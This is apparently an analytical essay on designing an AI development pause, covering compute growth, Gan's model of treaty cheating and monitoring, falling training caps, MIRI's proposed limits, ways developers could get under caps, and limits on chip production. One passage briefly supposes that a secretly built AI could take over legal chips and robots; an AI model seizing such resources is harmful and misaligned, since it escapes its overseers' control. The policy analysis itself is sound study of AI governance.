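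Davidson's alternative is close to Plan A*. He would ban new compute and new chip factories, then let AI improve slowly through software. He sees two drawbacks. Developers would have to deal with neuralese earlier, with weaker AI systems to help them. Better algorithms would also leak to secret projects, whereas a secret project cannot copy a data centre. To limit leaks, he suggests tighter security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale. Companies could also design their software and chips together, so that stolen software runs badly on other hardware.

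The best argument for letting legal compute grow is that it would shrink the share held by secret projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world's computing power then grew 10,000-fold, the missing 1.5% would shrink to about one part in 670,000 of the total. If legal compute did not grow, the hidden chips would remain 1.5% of the total, and their share could rise as old chips in registered data centres wore out.

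One of Plan A's authors made this kind of argument in the debate under AI Futures Project's announcement, to a reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry entirely. The author wrote that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, but that in a world with hardly any other chips, it might spend the 2030s making its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and end up a few years from automating AI research.

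The reader replied that spies would probably find such a project, and that most of its chips would break after about five years. The reader added that cheating under Plan A could do more damage, because a secretly built AI could take over some of the enormous stock of legal chips and robots. That last point seems right to me as far as it goes, because abundant legal compute protects against a hidden project only while the owners keep control of that compute.

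### An agreement with a clock

Compute that grows during a pause can weaken the deal even if nobody cheats. Gan models this with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, so the gap between them stays the same, but they keep adding chips.

Suppose the follower secretly starts again. It advances through its own research and by copying what the leader has already done. Copying closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less and less as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the time it needs to catch up is

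catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap, δ is the share of it that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. On the first day of the pause, catching up takes 12 months. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that starts cheating after a year needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The visible gap hasn't moved, but the leader has less than half as long to notice and respond.

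Gan then estimates how much monitoring it would take to deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the deal and 1.0 if both race openly. A country that breaks out successfully gets 3.2, but one that is caught in time ends up in the open race. With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. Achieving that chance of detection within 12 months takes fairly light monitoring, while achieving it within 5.7 months takes about twice as much.

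Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the deal. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring reaches that limit when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the deal |
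|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Responding to an alarm takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Each row changes only one thing, so the gains in the second and third rows cannot be added together. Shared safety research helps because it lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe under the deal from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the deal more valuable to keep.

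Deterrence here is weaker than it sounds, because with a 32% chance of getting caught, anyone who tries a breakout anyway has a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for, even on the first day.

Gan presents the calibration as an illustration and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. The dates depend heavily on those values. When he replaces the assumed risks of catastrophe with those from his own model of AI development, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let its rival cheat than restart, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. He also has to assume that overtaking the leader temporarily is valuable in itself, because in his example the leader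 still reaches the final milestone first.

If research capacity grows while capability stands still, a secret project launched later needs less time. That conclusion is more reliable than the dates.

### Would slower growth be enough?

Computing power grows much more slowly during Plan A's 2035–2040 pause than Gan assumes, so his date does not apply directly to the plan. His supplement tests different rates of compute growth, and the main text quotes the faster case in the table. In a separate test, he halves only the growth of the follower's research capacity, which lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3.

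Gan also gives a formula for two countries with equal capability and equal compute. If a breakout becomes decisive once it gains a lead worth 12 months of full-speed work, the deal lasts 12.4 months at his original growth rate. With Plan A's growth of 1.3 to 2 times a year, the same formula gives 60 months at the slowest rate, about enough for a five-year pause, and 22 months at the fastest.

But growing slowly during the pause does little good if the chips have piled up before it. The formula counts growth only from the start of the pause, and by then Plan A has already multiplied the world's computing power by about 1,000. By Gan's square-root rule, research could go about 32 times as fast as in 2030, so a lead that took 12 months to build in 2030 would take less than two weeks in 2035.

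Plan A also narrows the gap in computing power between the United States and China. In Forethought's figures, China's share of the world's computing power rises from 8% before the deal to 20% in 2040, while the American share falls from 80% to 35%. Davidson worries that China would then be better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed. In Gan's model, the deal also becomes harder to keep. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

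Freezing chips would remove this source of pressure. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stay the same as on the first day if compute did not grow. Under Plan A*, though, the catch-up time would still shrink, because better algorithms also speed up a secret project.

### The five-year halt with one input restrained

For the five-year example, the table shows how much potential effective compute would have grown by the end of the halt under each option. "Half pace" means that algorithms take two years to make one year's usual progress, which is the largest slowdown the sceptical reader expected from regulation. "Plan A's later pace" is growth in chips of about 1.6 times a year.

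| | Algorithms frozen | Algorithms at half pace | Algorithms unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips unrestricted | 1,024 | 16,000 | 249,000 |
| Chips at Plan A's later pace | 10 | 156 | 2,430 |
| Chips frozen | 1 | 16 | 243 |

If governments try to freeze algorithms but only halve the pace of algorithmic progress, they store up a 16,000-fold jump if they leave chips unrestricted and a 16-fold jump if they freeze chips too. Plan A* should store up even less, because developers would use better algorithms as they arrived.

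The comparison depends on governments being able to freeze chips, but they have a better chance of freezing factories and data centres than ideas. Freezing chips first is also easier to reverse. Davidson points out that if software alone proves too dangerous, governments can build more data centres, though that would take a while. If they build the data centres first and then find that they cannot police them, they have to persuade the owners to destroy them.

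## Setting a training cap and lowering it as algorithms improve

Even if the supply of chips were frozen, a developer could still use existing chips for a larger training run than any before. Most pause designs therefore also limit the computation a developer may use to train one model. Such a limit is easy to write down, but as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without exceeding it.

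### Why governments would count operations

Ideally, the law would limit what a model can do. But developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after they have released it, and by then somebody may have stolen it. Governments therefore use computation as a stand-in for risk, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A developer can work out the size of a run in advance:

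training FLOP = number of chips × useful operations per second on each chip × seconds of training

Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Chips never reach their full speed in practice, so suppose an H100 runs at about 40% of it, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take 1,000 H100s about a month.

The law also has to define what counts as an operation. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and a developer might claim that these operations should count for less. MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, counts the operations the chips perform or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It also treats anything that adjusts a model's parameters as training, including later fine-tuning.

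### A fixed cap loosens every year

A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP permits better models each year, because developers learn to get more out of the same computation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as the much older GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of this effect by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale. Better algorithms and data alone would add about 0.3 points a year if training computation stayed the same, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, a fixed cap would remove less than half of the progress. Models under the cap would gain 1.5 points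 over a five-year halt, which is more than the gap of about 1.05 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Progress would probably be slower than that under a real cap, because researchers could no longer test ideas in very large runs. But a designer who wants capability to stand still has to lower the cap as efficiency rises. To keep effective compute constant, the cap has to shrink as fast as efficiency grows:

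cap in year *t* = starting cap ÷ *g*ᵗ

Here *g* is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. If *g* is 3, the cap falls to a third of its starting level after one year and a ninth after two.

### MIRI's limits

MIRI's agreement starts with three limits.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
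| New models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training above 10²³ FLOP on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Before starting a training run in the monitored range, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The inspectors' agency can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

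The ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The largest runs were already far bigger, and Belfield gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which is 20 times the limit. MIRI expects models under the limit to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and wants some margin in case the algorithms improve. That margin is thin, because if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, the rate used in the agreement, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after one year.

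The lower limit of 10²² FLOP would not affect hobbyists, and nobody would cross it by accident. A training run of that size would take 16 H100s about a week, on MIRI's fairly optimistic assumptions about their speed, and those 16 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025.

The separate limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't stop people from using these models, but they can prevent large changes to them in a data centre.

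MIRI calls its numbers best guesses. The agency could also allow larger runs for purposes it judges safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

### Who could change the limits

An agency called the Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement and test models from the monitored range to see how much capability a given amount of training now produces. It could then change the limits, but an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would oversee it, and either country could veto a change. In an emergency, the agency's head could change a limit immediately for up to 30 days, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement. The old limit would then return unless both countries approved the change.

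The veto that stops one country from loosening the limits alone also lets one country block tighter ones. Algorithms become more efficient every year, so leaving the cap unchanged would in effect loosen it. A schedule that lowered the cap automatically unless both countries agreed to hold it would make the safer outcome the default. The emergency power would still be necessary because progress can be sudden. MIRI cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

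Andrea Miotti and a co-author had earlier drafted a treaty for a global compute cap with the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulation would begin at 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's lower limit. Their treaty would forbid countries to possess or use a model above the cap, and this ban would now cover the models that MIRI's draft treats as impossible to recall. Governments would review the cap at least once a year, and the drafters expect dangerous systems to need less computation over time. An annual review would keep up fairly well with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, but less well with a much faster one.

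Governments have set higher thresholds to trigger requirements for developers, not to ban training. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, made companies report runs above 10²⁶. Belfield notes that the 10²⁶ threshold was supposed to rise over time so that it would apply only to the few largest models. A cap meant to keep capability constant has to fall as algorithms improve, so governments couldn't simply turn a reporting threshold into a ban and keep raising it.

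### How fast do algorithms improve?

The falling cap depends almost entirely on *g*, and researchers' estimates of *g* differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

The figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and looks at pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The researchers started with a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data, then estimated how much less of each a developer needed every year to reach the same performance. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 times a year, and an estimate of about 3 from a study of prices among open models.

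The newer study by Ho, Denain and colleagues uses test scores. It assumes that

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

where *k* measures how much more computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, the researchers compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in one generation share the same training recipe. They got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If capability stays the same while *b* rises by that much, the computation needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

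The range around that figure runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The estimate is a factor of about 4 or 5 a year for two of the Llama generations and about 20 for the third, which the researchers could not explain. The central estimate rises to 9 if they track the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. They excluded models trained on a stronger model's outputs, so the study doesn't cover every way a developer could get under a cap.

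MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the training computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each of several levels, it fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model. The computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median trend line, and by a factor of 60 on an average weighted toward the levels the author trusts most. These figures include post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant or improves its reasoning.

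Catch-up is the right measure for a cap, because the cap has to stop people from reaching a known level of capability with less computation. But an estimate based on a trend line through a handful of models can be badly wrong. Epoch AI notes that the method has occasionally produced estimates of 30,000 times a year. Readers of MIRI's analysis also objected that newer models may do better on the tests because developers trained them for those tests, or because the questions had leaked into their training data. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought 16 to 26 times a year was reasonable, or maybe slightly high. The author's forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

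Epoch AI's newsletter gives a rough guess that algorithms become about 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. A designer should probably plan for more than 3 times a year, because the estimate of 3 leaves out post-training and the models of the past few years, but it is much harder to say how much more.

### Five years of a falling cap

Suppose the five-year halt starts with a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and governments lower that cap each year to hold capability constant. The last column shows how long one H100, running at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would take to reach the final cap.

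| Yearly efficiency gain | Cap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | One H100 reaches the final cap in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 119 days |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4 days |
| 10 | 10²³ | 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ | 7 hours |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | 40 minutes |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 seconds |

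At the start of the halt, the same chip would need 79 years. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. The final cap would still allow twice that much if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, but only about a fifteenth of it if efficiency grew sixfold each year.

The bottom row seems implausible because it implies that three seconds on one chip could train a model that today takes a month on 1,000 chips. A catch-up rate of 60 times a year may describe 2023 to 2025 well enough but be impossible to sustain down to such small runs.

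Some evidence also suggests that the formula exaggerates how far the cap must fall. It assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small runs as in large ones. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. If most improvements work like this, small runs gain much less from them, and the cap could fall more slowly. The same study implies only a 2.23-fold yearly gain at 10²³ FLOP, which would leave the cap at 1.8 × 10²² after five years.

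But those experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for large runs relies heavily on extrapolation. They also leave out better training data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for much of the recent progress and which might help small models as much as large ones. Ho and colleagues raise the same question about scale but did not have enough data to answer it.

Choosing the wrong rate can make the cap too loose or too tight. If governments plan for a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and the real gain is sixfold, the best legal model after five years will be trained with 32 times as much effective compute as intended. If the real gain is 16-fold, it will be trained with about 4,300 times as much. If they plan for a 16-fold gain and the real gain is threefold, the cap after five years will be about 4,300 times lower than it needs to be.

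Governments would do better to use the formula for a default schedule and correct it with tests of models trained near the cap. The tests would not catch every change quickly. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, their method usually took two to three months to detect it. It also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. During a pause, a regulator would have fewer new models to measure and would have none from people who were hiding their methods.

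### Would a falling cap outlaw ordinary computing?

A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP affects a small number of companies. After lowering the threshold for a few years, governments could be regulating training in university departments and people's homes.

MIRI's agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, about as much as a well-funded university laboratory has. Five years into the halt, such a laboratory could reach the lowered cap in about a week if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, or in under six hours if they became 6 times as efficient each year. Anyone with that many chips could then exceed the cap without inspectors noticing. To prevent that, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips along with the cap.

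MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If the limit starts at 16 H100s and falls by a factor of 3 each year, it reaches the level of those computers after about 3.5 to 4.5 years. If it falls by a factor of 6, it gets there in two to three years. MIRI raises this problem itself, and says it doubts that governments could monitor consumer computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

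One answer is to exempt models built for a single purpose and lower the cap only for general ones. A model that reads X-rays doesn't become more dangerous when somebody finds a way to train chatbots with less compute, and exempting such models would protect a lot of useful work. But inspectors would have to tell the two kinds apart before training, and they could not check every claim across millions of small computers. MIRI admits that even its definition of AI may be too broad and might need refining to exclude things like spellcheck and image recognition.

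The objection doesn't count against lowering the cap in the first year or two, when the cap still applies mainly to data centres. But it shows that lowering the cap cannot substitute indefinitely for slowing algorithmic research, which is why MIRI proposes to restrict that research too. Inspectors also cannot enforce a cap below a certain level, and the cap will reach that level sooner if algorithms improve faster.

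### Three ways around the cap

Even if governments knew *g* exactly, a limit on training would not fully limit capability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites four techniques that could produce a frontier-level model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, and spending more computation on inference.

A developer can make a model more capable without more training by using more computation at inference, either letting it reason for longer or having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more computation per answer. That hundredfold reduction is the gap between the old US reporting threshold and the threshold for MIRI's ban. None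 of the thresholds Ansari reviews, including those in European and US rules, imposes any requirement on inference.

Defenders can reply that extra inference uses more computing power for every answer, whereas training improves every copy of a model. Running a capped model at this level on a large scale therefore takes a lot of chips, which inspectors can look for. Governments can also monitor inference directly. Ansari finds that companies already use the basic technology for 15 of 20 possible monitoring and control methods. But he rates none of the 20 as adequate against a well-equipped state that runs the models itself, which is the most important case in a pause between rival powers.

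The reply is weakest if chip production continues. In the five-year example, the world ends up with 1,024 times as many chips, and owners could use them to run capped models for far longer on each problem. A cap on training is therefore more effective if governments also limit chips.

**Post-training.** The strongest models at the start of a pause will already have been trained with more compute than the cap allows, and a developer may be able to improve one with little additional compute. MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers this further training, and inspectors would monitor it from 10²² FLOP. Governments would have to apply the limit to the combined compute of all such runs on a model. Otherwise, a developer could keep improving it through a series of runs just under the limit. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improve, from 10²³ to 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP after five years if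 they become 3 times as efficient each year.

Nobody has much idea how much 10²³ FLOP could improve a model. Epoch AI says developers publish too little about their post-training for anyone to work out a reliable trend. Testing the modified models would help, but a regulator would learn that the limit was too high only after somebody had trained a model that showed it.

**Learning from a stronger model's outputs.** A small model can learn by imitating the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT and took about 3% as much computation to train. A saving of that size equals roughly three years of progress if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. A developer could get it on the first day of a pause, because the large models would still be available to copy.

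A distilled model is usually slightly less capable than the original, so distillation mainly spreads existing abilities. That offers some reassurance if existing models are safe, but little otherwise. Epoch AI also thinks that synthetic data, which models generate to train other models, can further reduce the compute needed for training.

Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP. The list of approved techniques covers ways of generating data, so the agency could leave distillation off the list. Governments could also count the computation used to generate the data toward the cap. Neither rule would do much about runs below the monitored range, where developers report nothing.

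### The price of holding capability still

A falling cap also affects what happens when the pause ends. Developers must wait until governments lift the cap to use better algorithms, which they could have used immediately under a fixed cap.

Suppose both caps start at the size of the last frontier run before the five-year halt, and chips and algorithms keep growing at the rates in the original example. When governments lift a fixed cap, potential effective compute jumps by a factor of 1,024, all of it from chips. When they lift a cap that fell by a factor of 3 each year, it jumps by a factor of 249,000. If algorithms instead improve by a factor of 6 each year and the cap falls at the same rate, the jump is about 8 million. As before, these are upper bounds that no single training run could reach.

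If the next few years of algorithmic progress would produce a dangerous model, a falling cap is worth the larger jump it leaves for later, because a fixed cap would let somebody build the model during the pause. If today's models leave a wide margin of safety, a fixed cap, or one that falls more slowly than algorithms improve, uses up some of that margin but leaves a smaller jump for later. Governments that choose the falling cap will also have to slow the research that reduces the compute needed for training, or raise the cap again in steps.

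## Halting or limiting the production of AI chips

When governments lift a training cap, developers can use all the chips that accumulated while it was in force. Governments could keep that stockpile small by limiting how many AI chips factories make. They would have few companies to monitor, because very few can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. But the same factories make chips for phones and computers, so a poorly targeted limit would do a lot of damage to other industries.

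### Who makes an AI chip

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. A lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $200 million, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors and lenses, and PauseAI thinks that probably no other company could.

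Chip factories, called fabs, use these machines to make logic, the part of a chip that does the calculations. Nvidia designs its chips but pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips so that data can move quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC then joins the logic and the memory in a step called advanced packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that no other packager currently matches TSMC's scale or success rate.

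| Stage | Main companies | What governments could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, Zeiss | Stop the sale of machines for new factories |
| Logic | TSMC | Cap output, approve designs or close production lines |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Cap high-bandwidth memory |
| Packaging | TSMC | Count and register finished chips |
| Delivery | Chip designers and their customers | Allow shipments only to monitored sites |

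Controls near the top of the table take longer to work. If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, the factories that already have them would keep running. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, so a ban on selling machines would mostly affect chips that companies hoped to make late in a five-year pause.

AI companies could also get more chips from existing factories. CNAS reports that they have expanded production largely by outbidding phone makers for space on TSMC's lines. They could keep doing this under a ban on new machines until they had taken most of the world's advanced capacity.

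Limiting high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging is a better way to restrict AI chips without restricting phones. Phones and laptops use ordinary memory, while nearly every major AI chip uses high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging. A manufacturer could try to build AI chips with ordinary memory, but those chips would move data much more slowly. Inspectors could also compare memory shipments with the number of chips TSMC declares. If memory makers ship enough high-bandwidth memory for two million chips and TSMC declares one million, inspectors would need an explanation for the difference.

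### China's own factories

Most of these companies are in the United States or in countries friendly to it, but China is trying to build its own supply chain. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines because of export controls. PauseAI cites a June 2024 report that SMIC could make fairly advanced chips with older machines, though many of them were faulty. SMIC was then about three years behind in AI chips, and China's lithography company, SMEE, was several generations behind ASML.

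That evidence is more than two years old, and SMIC was catching up quickly at the time. In May 2026, CNAS still described China as severely short of chips. China's factories therefore matter less for current world chip production than for what would happen if TSMC stopped production and they continued. Any halt meant to last five years has to include them or rely on measures for countries outside the agreement.

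### From tracking chips to closing factories

The mildest measure lets factories make any number of chips but ship them only to monitored data centres. Companies would record every transfer from the factory through testing and packaging to installation. Officials would normally block shipments anywhere else. Governments could end this measure in a day, since nobody would have closed a factory or lost a job. But it would not reduce the number of chips available when the pause ends.

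Quotas do limit that number. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare them to taxes. Governments set the limit in advance, as a tax code defines taxable income, then enforce it through licences and check it afterwards with audits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes factory checks that would involve inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and stock audits. The inspectors would also have to verify the factory's claimed capacity, because an owner who understated it could hide unauthorised production.

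Quotas on chip production are still an unusual idea. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's and the one from Al Ramiah and colleagues cap production.

A quota on AI chips is simple to raise, but an overhang can build up in factories instead of data centres. Suppose TSMC spends the pause building factories for phone chips. When the quota ends, AI companies can again outbid phone makers for factory capacity, and AI chip output will jump. To prevent this, governments would have to limit new factories or lithography machines as well.

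A freeze on chip generations would let factories make only existing designs, and inspectors would check production against a list of authorised chips. Factories could still make more of those chips, so a freeze works best alongside a production quota. When the freeze ends, designers could have several years of improvements ready, but factories would need time to put them into production.

Governments could also close the factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips and rates how ready the tools for it are. It rates verified factory closure as high, meaning that no technical obstacle remains, because satellites and electricity records would show whether a factory was running. It gives inspections of working factories only a medium rating because they would still take significant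 effort to implement.

During a moratorium on AI chips, rival countries can easily tell whether a whole factory has closed, but closing it also stops production of phone chips. If the factory stays open to make phone chips, inspectors have to go inside to check what it is making. Governments could avoid part of this problem by closing only the lines that stack high-bandwidth memory and package AI chips, though satellites would be much less useful for checking that.

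Chip factories are fragile, so restarting them after a closure would probably take months at least. During the closure, their owners would have to maintain the clean rooms and keep the engineers employed while selling nothing. The five-year example shows how much of the later jump each measure would prevent.

### The five-year example with limits on production

The growth rates are the same as before, and for simplicity no chips wear out. The restriction applies only to chip production, so algorithms keep improving.

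| Limit on production | Chip stock after five years | Potential effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 249,000 |
| Output frozen at its present rate | 8 | 1,900 |
| Complete halt after a one-year delay | 4 | 972 |
| Immediate halt | 1 | 243 |

The figure of 8 assumes that factories keep adding chips at the first day's rate for five years. If the stock is quadrupling every year, that rate is about 1.39 times the original stock per year (1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4). Over five years, this adds 6.9 times the original stock, for a total of 7.9 times.

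The baseline for such a quota affects how fast the stock of chips grows. If the quota limited each year's output to the total for the year before the pause, instead of the rate on the first day of the pause, factories could add only 75% of the original stock each year. After five years, the stock would be 4.75 times its original size instead of 8 times.

Growth may be slower than the example assumes. CNAS says production of AI computing power is growing more than threefold a year. If production triples each year, the first three figures for the chip stock become 243, about 6.5 and 3, and the order of the options does not change.

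Even a generous quota, which freezes output but lets factories keep producing at full speed, removes more than 99% of the growth in chips. Most of the 1,024-fold growth would have come from chips that factories could not make until the last two years.

A complete halt that starts 18 months late leaves the same number of chips as a freeze on output that starts at once. A government that needs a year to negotiate could therefore still prevent most of the buildup, as long as it actually stops production at the end of that year. Companies would certainly try to stock up before the deadline, but they might not get many extra chips. TSMC's production lines for the most advanced AI chips have run at or above their planned capacity since late 2025, so making more AI chips would mean making fewer chips for other customers.

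### Why a quota should not count chips

The frozen-output figure assumes that governments measure output in computing power. If they instead allow the same number of chips each year, and each chip's performance doubles every two years, the stock of computing power grows about 20-fold over the five years instead of 8-fold. If performance doubles every year, the stock grows 63-fold.

Manufacturers would also have a reason to make each chip as large as possible. They already package several pieces of silicon together as one product, and a limit on the number of products would encourage them to put more pieces in each.

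Governments could avoid this by limiting the total number of operations per second that a year's chips can perform. This measure is also imperfect because, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note, a chip's usefulness for training also depends on how fast it can move data in and out of memory and exchange data with other chips. A company could improve a chip's memory without changing its rated speed, and the chip would spend less time waiting for data. They still prefer operations as the main measure because the alternatives are complicated, and suggest using memory and communication speeds for secondary checks. For a production quota, a separate limit on high-bandwidth memory would address much of this problem, and only three companies would have to report it.

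### Dismantling the supply chain

David Krueger, an AI researcher, would go further and get rid of both the advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would agree to this in a treaty that let them check on each other. They could buy out the companies and offer a good price for unregistered chips that people handed in. They might also have to keep track of people who had worked in the industry, in case some started again in secret.

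Krueger's main argument for removing AI chips early is that it would limit surveillance. As better algorithms make dangerous AI cheaper to build, governments that leave the chips in place must either monitor more and more people or do too little and then panic after a disaster, perhaps even bombing data centres. Removing the chips early would avoid both outcomes, and governments would at most need to monitor people in a fairly small industry.

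He thinks consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much lately. A reader asked whether that meant closing TSMC entirely, since people would presumably still want new ones. The proposal would close much of the advanced chip industry but does not specify exactly where the closures would stop, and the cost depends heavily on that limit.

MIRI considered decommissioning the chips and their supply chain but decided against it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that the main advantage of decommissioning both is that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build what it needed, leaving the others plenty of time to intervene. If the chips stayed in place, a breakout could be quick. MIRI chose the milder design as a compromise between what would work and what governments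 might accept, and says it may not have found the best balance.

Halting chip production is a poor fit for a five-year pause because rebuilding would take so long. If it took the world a decade, a halt intended to last five years would last fifteen. Countries that cooperated openly could probably rebuild faster than a rogue working alone, but they would first have to find enough skilled people. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, expect a shortage of such people to limit how fast chip production can grow over the next decade, even with the factories open. TSMC's knowledge is also spread across its teams, so no single employee could teach a successor how to run the whole process.

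The same delay would make the restart much safer. New chips would arrive over several years as factories opened, instead of all being available on the day the law changed. Developers would still have five or more years of better algorithms, but very little hardware to run them on. So dismantling makes most sense for people who, like MIRI, expect a pause to last for decades, or who doubt that governments can control existing chips.

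### What a production limit would cost

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI. Without new chips, much of that spending would have no purpose, and some half-finished data centres would stand empty. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, where customers have booked all the capacity of its fourth factory before construction has begun. Some supporters of a hardware moratorium accept that it would probably cause a recession, but argue that the recession would be survivable and that waiting would make the eventual one worse.

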